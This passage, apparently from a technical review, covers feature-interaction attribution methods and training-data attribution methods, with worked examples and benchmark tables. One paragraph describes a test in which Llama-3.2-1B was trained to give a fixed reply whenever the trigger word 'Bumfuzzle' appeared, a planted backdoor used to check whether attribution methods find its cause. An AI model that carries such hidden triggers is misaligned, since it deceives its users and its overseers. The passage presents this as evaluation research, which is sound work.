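For AND, the interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the two features together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. For OR, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because each feature makes the other redundant. A model that averages the two features, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, also has Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, but its interaction term is 0.

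Features that cancel out can get scores of zero. The function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At the input (1, 1), either feature alone would give an output of 1, but together they give 0. Both Shapley values are 0, as they would be for features that the model ignores, while the interaction term is −2. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows the same problem for Integrated Gradients on a neural network that computes XOR. With a baseline of zeros, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) get identical scores.

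Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give an example from real data. They trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance. They then added his features one at a time, in two different orders, and recorded the change in percentage points:

| Order | Sex | Second class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
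| Sex, class, age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +27 |

Once the forest has the boy's sex, adding that he travelled in second class lowers his predicted chances by 7 points, and adding his age instead raises them by 27. Adding both raises them by 75 points, so the interaction between class and age is 75 + 7 − 27 = 55 points. Class therefore lowers his chances if added before age but raises them if added after. The SHAP scores, 24 points for class and 41 for age, don't show that second class helps him only because he is a child.

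### The Shapley-Taylor index

With more than two features, the interaction of a pair depends on which other features are present. If T is a set of other features, the interaction of i and j in the presence of T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

An interaction index averages these values over different sets T. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the Shapley interaction index, an early extension of Shapley values to groups, does not satisfy completeness. For AND, it gives 1/2 to each feature and 1 to the pair. These scores add up to 2, but the output rises by only 1.

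*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced a version that does add up. The user chooses the largest group size k that will get a score. For k = 2, the scores are

φᵢ = v(i) − v(none)

φᵢⱼ = average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over all orders of arrival

where T contains the features that arrive before both i and j. AND then gets 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, while OR gets 1, 1 and −1. The method needs only forward passes and a definition of "absent", so it works on any model.

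However, the index's scores for groups of size k also include all interactions of larger groups, so they can't show whether k features act together by themselves or only as part of a larger group. For example, at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, no pair in f = x₁x₂x₃ has an effect without the third feature, yet for k = 2 each pair gets a score of 1/3. The function (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/3 gets the same scores, although every pair in it does have an effect by itself. Only the scores for k = 3 distinguish the two functions.

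Completeness can't show whether an estimate used enough random orders, because the scores from each order already add up correctly, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes. The same is true of ordinary Shapley values.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues' method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The Integrated Gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so a second round can measure how much feature j contributed to that score. For two different features, the result is

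Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The second derivative in this formula measures how fast the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature changes. Subtracting all of feature i's interactions from its Integrated Gradients score φᵢ leaves its main effect, Γᵢᵢ. The main effects and interactions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = 1/4. Each feature has an Integrated Gradients score of 1/2, and subtracting the interaction of 1/4 leaves a main effect of 1/4. The table compares the two methods on smooth versions of the logical functions, with the pair's score being the sum of Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁.

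| Function at (1, 1) | Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor: 1, 2, pair | Integrated Hessians: 1, 2, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, −1 | 3/4, 3/4, −1/2 |
| Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |

Both methods distinguish all four functions. But the name "main effect" is misleading in Integrated Hessians, which gives each feature of AND a main effect of 1/4 even though neither changes the output on its own.

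The method needs a model with useful second derivatives. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the formula would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, (1/b) · log(1 + e^(bz)), without retraining the network. Lowering b makes the network smoother, so the integral needs fewer points and less computing time, but the network also becomes less faithful to the original. For a network with one layer, they prove that the number of points needed grows at most with b².

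The interactions helped explain why two models disagreed about the film-review sentence "this movie was not bad". The transformer DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, whereas the main interactions in the convolutional network were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

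### Finding the few interactions that matter

A text of 1,000 word pieces has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Occlusion takes 1,001 forward passes to score the single word pieces, but the Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 takes 500,501 for one order of arrival. Integrated Hessians can get one word piece's interactions with all the others by differentiating the gradient once, so covering every word piece takes 1,000 differentiations at each point of the integral.

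Newer methods avoid scoring every group because most interactions are tiny. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled interactions from many samples for language models and found that the vast majority were close to zero. A method that can directly find the small fraction that are large can skip the rest.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with a Fourier transform, which writes the output for every set S of present features as a sum:

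v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The sum runs over all groups T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of features that S and T share. The coefficient F(T) measures the importance of group T. The pair's coefficient is +1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR. Multiplying these by 4 gives the interaction terms of +1 and −1 from the start of this section. Once the large coefficients are known, simple formulas convert them into Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor scores and other indices.

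SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It hides features in patterns that sort the coefficients into 256 bins, and computes the sum of each bin from the model's outputs. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one that matters.
2. It repeats the runs after switching selected features between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. The choice of switches comes from an error-correcting code, which tolerates some misread signs.
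3. It uses the coefficients found so far to clear up bins that contained several large ones, and repeats until it finds no more.

At the settings Kang and colleagues used, SPEX takes roughly 38,000 model passes for 1,000 features and can find groups of up to about five interacting features. Earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20 features. SPEX predicted the model's outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score only single features. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods gave positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identified the double negative.

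Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate an error. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that one should not pull the lever when a trolley is heading away from five people. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the classic puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because it shows only that these words together lowered the score for "true".

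Tens of thousands of passes are still too many for most uses of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by using a second regularity, called hierarchy. When a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. When one feature was removed from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining group also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy. Including the time to train the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on a small text model and five times as fast on CLIP, a model that compares images with captions.

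Butler and colleagues' evidence for hierarchy comes from coefficients that SPEX had already found, for 20 samples in each of two tasks. XOR has no hierarchy, because the pair has a large coefficient while each feature alone has a coefficient of zero. Decision trees are hard to fit to such functions, since splitting on either feature alone brings no improvement. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does worse when interactions are few but not hierarchical.

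ProxySHAP is a more recent successor. ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, split the problem in two:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly, with a faster algorithm that also handles deep trees, and estimates the second from the same model runs. Across 54 datasets, its errors were lower, often by orders of magnitude, than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP's regression to interactions. It also worked with more than 1,000 features.

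However, correcting for the trees' errors can make the estimates worse, because the correction's random error grows with the number of features n and the group size k. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model runs is much larger than n^(k−1). For groups of three among 1,000 features, that means far more than a million runs. On CLIP, the corrected version took about ten times as long and gave no better estimates. Leaving the correction out is therefore better for most users with long inputs, although the result then describes the trees. Some of the tested models were boosted trees, which favours a method built on trees, but ProxySHAP also led on other types of model.

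For some purposes, users don't need interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic. A method without interactions searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500 evaluations. The comparison puts ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because it had only a tenth of the evaluations that its creators used in similar experiments. The result still suggests that single scores can be enough to find a few important parts, even if they can't show how those parts work together.

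### XAI-Units: networks built by hand

For most trained networks, nobody knows the true interactions, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, get around this by building small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour:

- **Weighted sum:** each feature contributes independently.
- **Switch:** a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of another feature.
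- **Cancellation:** one feature cancels the effect of another.
- **AND and OR:** all features, or at least one, must be true.
- **Shattered gradients:** the gradient jumps, so a tiny change in the input can change it sharply.

The comparison covered seven methods on 1,000 samples per behaviour. Each sample had ten features, or twenty for cancellation. The table gives the average squared difference from the expected scores, except in the last column. That column covers shattered gradients, which have no expected scores, so it measures how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly. Lower is better in every column.

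| Method | Weighted sum | Switch | Cancellation | AND | OR | Shattered gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 | 1.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.9 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 2.1 |
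| LIME, ordinary fit | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 2.0 |
| LIME, sparse fit | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 2.8 |

Every method does well on the weighted sum, and the methods differ when features interact. But the expected scores are partly a convention. Suppose a feature x = 2 has weight 1 when a switch is off and weight 3 when it is on. With the switch on, the output is 6. The benchmark's expected scores are 6 for x and 0 for the switch, because it measures the switch's effect with x set to zero. The Shapley values are 4 for x and 2 for the switch, which gives the switch some credit for tripling the weight. The benchmark counts that as an error, so the switch column doesn't show that Integrated Gradients handles interactions better than Shapley values.

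The cancellation column has a similar problem. If x would add 2 and another feature cancels it, the benchmark's correct scores are 2 and −2, while the exact Shapley values are 1 and −1. The gradient-based methods give 0 and 0, as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule did for max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is a real failure. Scores of half the correct size have a quarter of the squared error of scores of zero. That is close to the ratio of 0.055 to 0.175, so most of the error for Shapley values probably comes from the convention.

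In the benchmark, the correct attribution for both AND and OR splits the credit equally. When all ten features are true, each should get 0.2 under either rule, so a method can get a perfect result in both columns without distinguishing AND from OR.

KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the method that uses random orders, but its error on AND is 35 times as large. Lee, Wong and colleagues attribute the poor results of KernelSHAP and LIME to the linear models that both methods fit. That can't be the whole explanation for KernelSHAP, because its regression returns exact Shapley values if it uses every set of features. A more likely cause is sampling too few of these sets, although ten features have only 1,024.

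The benchmark also exposed an error in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. One test includes features that have no effect on the predicted probabilities, and DeepLIFT should score them zero. Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Fixing this reduced the error to 0.000. Tests with known answers are especially useful for finding such mistakes because the correct result doesn't depend on a convention.

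### Can scores separate relevant from irrelevant inputs?

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) test only whether inputs that the answer depends on score higher than irrelevant ones, which avoids the question of how to split credit. Their 21 datasets combine AND, OR and XOR in different ways and add irrelevant inputs for comparison. They tested 14 attribution methods on convolutional networks and small transformers, and trained 404,880 networks in total, including those retrained on masked data. The main results cover only networks that classified every sample correctly.

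A method fails on a sample if it scores an irrelevant input higher than one needed to determine the answer. For example, all inputs of an AND are needed to determine an output of 1, but a single false input is enough to determine an output of 0. The second column of the table gives the failure rate, averaged over the two classes. The other columns show how often a simple rule could reproduce the network's predictions by adding up average scores, either for single inputs or for pairs.

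| Method | Failure rate | Predictions reproduced, single inputs | Predictions reproduced, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 50% | 63% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 58% | 62% |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 58% | 64% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 51% | 67% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Attention weights | 48% | 60% | 76% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% | 53% | 61% |

Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate of all 14 methods, but still failed on about a quarter of the samples. XOR was the hardest function for the methods overall. This difficulty is partly unavoidable when each input gets a single score. When both inputs of an XOR are true and the baseline is false for both, the inputs' exact Shapley values are zero, so they can't rank above irrelevant inputs.

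SHAP-IQ estimates interactions, but its failure rate of 52% is only weak evidence against interaction scores. To compare it with the other methods, Schwenke and Atzmueller reduced its pair scores to one score per input by taking the largest in each row, which discards much of what the pairs could show. The last column is also only weak evidence in favour of interaction scores. Using pairs helped every method, including those that only score single inputs, whose scores Schwenke and Atzmueller copied into a table of pairs. The improvement must therefore come at least partly from the rule that combines the scores.

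Schwenke and Atzmueller tested attribution methods by masking every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one, then training a new network on what was left. The new network's accuracy differed from what the remaining inputs logically allowed by 22 to 54 percentage points, depending on the method, when averaged over the datasets. The new networks could apparently get the answer partly from which positions were masked, so good accuracy after masking doesn't prove that a method kept the right inputs.

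Some of the failures may come from the trained networks rather than the attribution methods. A network can classify every sample correctly while its numeric output still shifts a little with the irrelevant inputs, and a faithful method should then give those inputs nonzero scores. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this. They also argue that XOR-like relations are rare in images and text, where a class usually consists of patterns that combine like AND and OR, but they did not test this claim on real data.

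### From small networks to language models

Results on hand-built networks don't carry over reliably even to small trained ones. When Lee, Wong and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data, the error of Integrated Gradients on the switch rose from 0.000 to 0.084. Shapley values from random orders then had the lowest error, which stayed at about 0.074. On shattered gradients, the error of gradient times input rose from 1.9 to 96.6. A trained network can compute the same outputs in a different way, and it may have learned the task imperfectly, so the expected scores may no longer describe what it does.

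Their experiment with a language model shows that a method can identify a known cause in a model simplified for the test, yet give it little credit in a more normal one. They trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to give a fixed one-word reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and both did so every time. In the version with more aggressive training, feature ablation put all of the positive credit on the trigger word, while Shapley values from random orders put 67% there and Integrated Gradients 4%. But this training had also reduced the model's accuracy on school maths problems from about 50% to 8%. In the version that kept its abilities, feature ablation put only 8% of the credit on the trigger word, and no method did better.

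Real tasks rarely have even one known cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead compared scores for words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on four general properties, using the transformers BERT and BART. No attribution method was best on all four properties, and the study did not include larger language models.

For large models, researchers can check whether a list of interactions predicts the model's output on new masked texts, as Kang and colleagues did. But random masks hide about half the text. With 1,000 features, around 95% of masks leave between 469 and 531 visible, so the check covers almost no texts close to the full prompt. A list could predict the output well on these half-empty texts and still be wrong about the full prompt, which is the one the user wants to understand. Removing only the most important features stays closer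 to the full prompt. SPEX also did better than single-feature methods on that test for long inputs.

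## Which methods relate one sample to another?

Most attribution methods score the features of one sample at a time. Some use other samples as background data, but only for comparison. Concept vectors (directions inside a model that represent an idea such as "striped") use other samples only to find the direction. If a bank's model rejects two applicants and debt gets the most negative score in both attributions, the scores don't show which past loans led the model to weigh debt so heavily. They are also only weak evidence that the model rejected both applicants for the same reason.

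Other techniques relate samples directly by swapping values between rows, combining attributions from a whole dataset, looking for a similar sample with a different outcome, or scoring the training samples.

### Permutation importance and SAGE

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling needs more than one row, so Captum's version requires a batch of samples.

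Suppose a dataset has eight samples, in which x₁ takes each value from 1 to 4 twice, once with x₂ = 1 and once with x₂ = −1. The correct answer is x₁, but the model computes x₁ + x₂, so its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error by 2.5 on average, but a shuffle that swaps every 1 with a 4 and every 2 with a 3 raises it by 5. Because of this variation, Captum's *Feature Permutation* has a setting for averaging over several shuffles. Shuffling x₂ leaves the error at 1, because the error is x₂², which is 1 for either sign. A feature can therefore have a permutation importance of zero even though the model uses it.

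SAGE, which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2020, computes Shapley values for the model's accuracy over a dataset. v(S) is the negative of the model's average error when it has only the features in S. If the software averages over the absent features, the eight samples give v(none) = −1.25, v(1) = 0, v(2) = −2.25 and v(both) = −1.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the SHAP scores | 1 | 1 |
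| Permutation importance | 2.5 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1.25 | −1 |

The SHAP scores show that both features move the output equally. Only SAGE shows that x₂ makes the predictions worse. The SAGE scores add up to 0.25, which is how much lower the model's error is than the error from always predicting the average.

Shuffling can create impossible rows, just as background data can. Captum can shuffle a group of columns together, which keeps linked columns such as age and life stage consistent, but every column in the group gets the same score. Neither permutation importance nor SAGE shows which rows behave alike, because both reduce the dataset to one number per feature.

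### Clustering attributions

A user can find outputs that may share a reason by computing an attribution for every sample and grouping the samples with similar scores. This can work better than grouping the inputs, because all the scores are in units of the output, and because features that the model ignores have little effect on the grouping.

Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach in 2019 on a classifier trained on photographs. They computed an LRP map for each picture of a horse, shrank the maps to the same size and clustered them. In one cluster, the maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier predict "horse". Only some of the horse pictures had the tag, so averaging all the maps could have hidden the classifier's reliance on it.

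However, samples can have similar scores for different reasons. Shapley values can't distinguish a bank that requires both a job and a guarantor from one that requires either. If a bank required both in one region and either in another, clustering by Shapley values would put the two regions' approved applicants together. Clustering by interactions would separate them, but takes more passes through the model.

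### The nearest sample with another outcome

A rejected applicant may find it more useful to see a similar person who got the loan. The software searches the dataset for the closest sample with a different outcome, often called the nearest unlike neighbour. Because this neighbour is a real sample, its combination of features is possible, whereas an algorithm that constructs a counterfactual by changing features may produce an impossible combination.

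Which approved applicant is closest depends on the measure of distance. Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 euros and owes 12,000. Approved applicant A earns 34,000 and owes 12,000, while B earns 30,000 and owes 9,000. In euros, B is closer, at 3,000 compared with 4,000 for A. But if incomes typically vary by 20,000 and debts by 5,000, dividing each difference by these amounts makes A closer, at 0.2 compared with 0.6 for B. An explanation based on the closest approved applicant would therefore suggest that the applicant should owe less under the first measure, but earn more under the second.

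The neighbour can also serve as the baseline for an attribution, so that only the features on which the two people differ get credit. But in sparse data, the nearest approved applicant may be too different for the comparison to be much use. The neighbour may also have had no effect on how the model learned, and measuring that effect requires a different kind of method.

### Influence functions

Training data attribution estimates how an output would change if the model had trained without a particular sample. The direct method is to remove the sample and retrain, but doing this for each of 50,000 training samples takes 50,000 training runs.

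Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining with a technique from statistics. Let L(z) be the loss, or error, on sample z, and let the trained parameters θ minimise the average loss over n training samples. The gradient ∇L(z) here shows how the loss changes with the parameters, not with the input. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If we increase the weight of sample z slightly, the parameters move in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). Removing the sample means changing its weight by −1/n, which gives

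change in parameters ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A very simple model has one parameter θ and predicts that value for every input. If the training samples are 1, 2 and 9 and the loss is (θ − z)², the best θ is their mean, 4. The Hessian is 2, and the gradient for the sample 9 is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10. For the removal of 9, the formula gives a predicted shift in the mean of (1/3) × (1/2) × (−10) = −1.67. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −2.5.

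The prediction is too small because the formula still divides by n = 3 although only two samples remain. The one-step Newton approximation corrects for the removed sample's share of the curvature. Here that share is 1/3, so the corrected prediction is −1.67 / (1 − 1/3) = −2.5. With a thousand samples, the uncorrected formula would be off by only 0.1%.

The effect of removing a group is harder to estimate. For the samples 2 and 9, the formula predicts shifts of 0.67 and −1.67, which add up to −1, but removing both actually shifts the mean by −3. For a mean, the predicted shift equals the true shift times the share of the data that remains. If a bank deletes half its records, adding up the influences gives only half the true shift in the mean, however large the dataset is.

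The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They estimate H⁻¹∇L(z_test) from Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They do this once per test sample and then multiply the result by every training sample's gradient. The method needs the trained model and its training data, but no other models.

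For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, influence functions closely predicted the effect of retraining without each of the 500 most influential training images. For a small convolutional network, Koh and Liang started each retraining from the already trained parameters, which is a milder test than training from scratch. Deep networks also violate the method's assumptions, because their loss is not convex and training rarely reaches a minimum.

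A training sample's influence on a prediction can differ from its similarity to the test sample. For one test image of a 7, Koh and Liang found a training image of another 7 that made the model less likely to give the right answer. Similarity alone would have suggested that this training image was helpful.

### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measured what happened during training instead of what removal would do. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each based on a few samples. Their method, TracIn, credits each training sample with the reduction in the test sample's loss at the steps that used it. In practice it looks only at saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

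score(z, z_test) = Σₖ ηₖ · ∇L(wₖ, z) · ∇L(wₖ, z_test)

Here wₖ is the k-th checkpoint and ηₖ is the step size at that stage. When the score is positive, a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on the test sample. The method resembles Integrated Gradients, but its path runs through the model's parameters instead of its inputs. In the ideal version, which follows every training step, the scores of all training samples add up to the total reduction in loss on the test sample.

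TracIn needs no Hessian and no retraining, but it does need checkpoints saved during training. Ten checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters take 280 GB at 4 bytes per parameter. One advantage of using checkpoints is that two identical training samples get the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version of TracIn almost certainly gives them different scores, because training uses them at different moments.

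TracIn also differs from influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example, in how it treats copies. If a training set contains two copies of a text, deleting one may change almost nothing, although together they matter a great deal. Pruthi and colleagues therefore consider the effect of removal the worse thing to measure. But someone deciding whether to delete one of the copies needs to know what deleting it would change, while TracIn is better for finding where a behaviour came from.

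To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. Mislabelled images should rank high because they don't fit the rest of the data. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The test shows that TracIn is good at finding unusual samples, which is useful for cleaning data, but not that its scores predict the effect of removing a sample.

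### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went back to retraining, on a very large scale. They trained many models on random subsets of the training data and fitted a linear function that predicts the output for one target image from the list of samples in each subset:

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, where the sum runs over the training samples i in S

The weight θᵢ is the score of training sample i. The method resembles LIME, but uses training samples instead of features and a training run instead of a forward pass. Few training images should matter for any one target, so the method penalizes the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero.

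For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images. At 17 seconds per network, this takes about a week on eight A100 GPUs. The same networks are used for every target image, so explaining another image requires no more training.

The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of networks trained on new random halves of the training data. They also showed that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data) was enough to make the networks misclassify the image. Changing the labels of 35 chosen training images had the same effect.

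The largest positive weights tend to belong to training images that resemble the target, which helped Ilyas and colleagues find test images with near copies in the training data. They also clustered images, using each image's list of weights as its coordinates. Images in the same cluster depend on similar sets of training samples, so clustering is another way to find outputs with a common source.

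Datamodels describe a way of training rather than one trained model, because each weight averages over networks trained with different random seeds. Weights fitted to subsets of one size can also give wrong predictions for subsets of another size. For example, the three pairs of the samples 1, 2 and 9 have means of 1.5, 5 and 5.5. Giving the samples weights of 0.5, 1 and 4.5, with no constant, and adding the weights in each pair reproduces these means exactly. But adding all three weights predicts 6 for the full set, whose mean is 4.

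Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aimed for similar accuracy with far fewer models. TRAK works in four steps:

1. Approximate the network by a function that is linear in its parameters, so that each sample's gradient plays the part of its features.
2. Shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply the one-step Newton approximation, which works well for simple linear classifiers.
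4. Repeat this for several independently trained models and average the results.

To compare methods, Park and colleagues defined the linear datamodeling score. They trained new models on random subsets, added up the attribution scores of the samples in each subset, and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Influence functions and TracIn were about as fast as TRAK but predicted the outputs much less well. The measure assumes that attribution scores add up, and it uses random subsets, so a method can do well on it and still fail when a user deletes many closely related samples.

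TRAK's accuracy depends on averaging. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) tested it on a small network for handwritten digits:

| Version of TRAK | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25 random projections per model | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 projections with random units switched off | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

One model with 25 altered runs did better than five separately trained models, which makes TRAK more practical when training takes a lot of compute. About half of the improvement for a single model came from averaging over random projections alone.

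The projection can also make influential samples harder to identify. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that shrinking the gradients from d numbers to k reduces the scores of truly influential samples to about k/d of their original size, while the scores of unrelated samples may shrink less. If k is too small, the scores no longer distinguish influential samples from unrelated ones.

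The four methods differ most in what a user must train or keep:

| Method | Extra models to train | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | None | The final parameters |
| TracIn | None | Checkpoints from the training run |
| Datamodels | Thousands or more | Each model's training subset and its outputs |
| TRAK | A handful | Shrunken gradients of all training samples, for each model |

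All four also need the training data. Someone who uses a company's model through an interface can't apply any of them.

### Tests against retraining on language models

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the language model, beats gradient-based attribution methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. This may be partly because many benchmarks test whether a method can find the text that states a fact, not whether removing that text would change the model's output.

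Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the second question directly in *dattri-LLM*, a paper on a software library of the same name. They further trained three language models on 512 short texts. For each of 50 randomly chosen texts, they repeated the training without that text and recorded how the loss changed on 64 new texts. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and these changes, followed in brackets by the seconds needed to attribute all 64 texts. A dash means the method exceeded the limits on memory or disk space, or could not run.

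| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | 0.845 (1,137) | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28) | 0.639 (103) | 0.633 (170) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10) | 0.526 (51) | 0.437 (73) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846) | 0.275 (28,026) | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 (17) | 0.434 (447) | 0.402 (3,444) |
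| TrackStar | 0.523 (34) | 0.332 (289) | 0.374 (368) |

EK-FAC computes influence functions using a compact approximation of the Hessian, and TrackStar compares compressed gradients from the trained model. The other methods take the training run into account. AdamW-influence traces a sample's effect through the later updates of AdamW, the optimiser that trained these models. MAGIC differentiates through the whole run, and SOURCE approximates this by splitting the run into segments. The versions of AdamW-influence with fewer entries average the scores from ten random selections.

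On GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the two best methods came close to the true ranking, but both ran out of memory on a model twelve times as large, even with a 183 GB GPU. Keeping only some of the gradient entries made AdamW-influence feasible on all three models. With 8,192 entries, it was the most accurate method that finished on the two larger models.

These results are encouraging but come from easy conditions. The training run had only 16 updates with a small step size, so the parameters barely moved, which suits methods based on derivatives. Liu and colleagues removed one text at a time and used one random seed per model. They also developed the library and ran the comparison themselves. Their library can attribute outputs of models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs, but they measured only speed and memory at that size and did not test accuracy.

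Some of these methods can score features and samples together. If a training text's effect is a sum over its word pieces, its score can be divided among them. Liu and colleagues show this for a sentence about a stingray that feeds on "caridean", which the model should complete with "shrimp". In a training text about the same animal, EK-FAC scored "of caridean" highest, while a plain product of gradients scored a fragment of "hunts" highest. Nobody has checked these word scores by editing the text and retraining.

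If an artist claims that a model learned from her work, each side could pick the attribution method that supports its case. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns about this risk and argues that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of the training data's influence.

### A guarantee for predicting deletions

All these methods can be wrong by an unknown amount. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a method that predicts how a model would behave if a given set of samples had been missing from its training data. The user can reduce this method's error by using more computation.

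Most earlier methods assume that the effects of samples add up. Gunn objects that more computation can't remove the error from this assumption, and that it may be large when someone deletes many related samples, such as all of an artist's work. The remedy is to include higher-order terms. In the example of 1, 2 and 9, let w be the share of the sample 9 that we remove. The mean becomes

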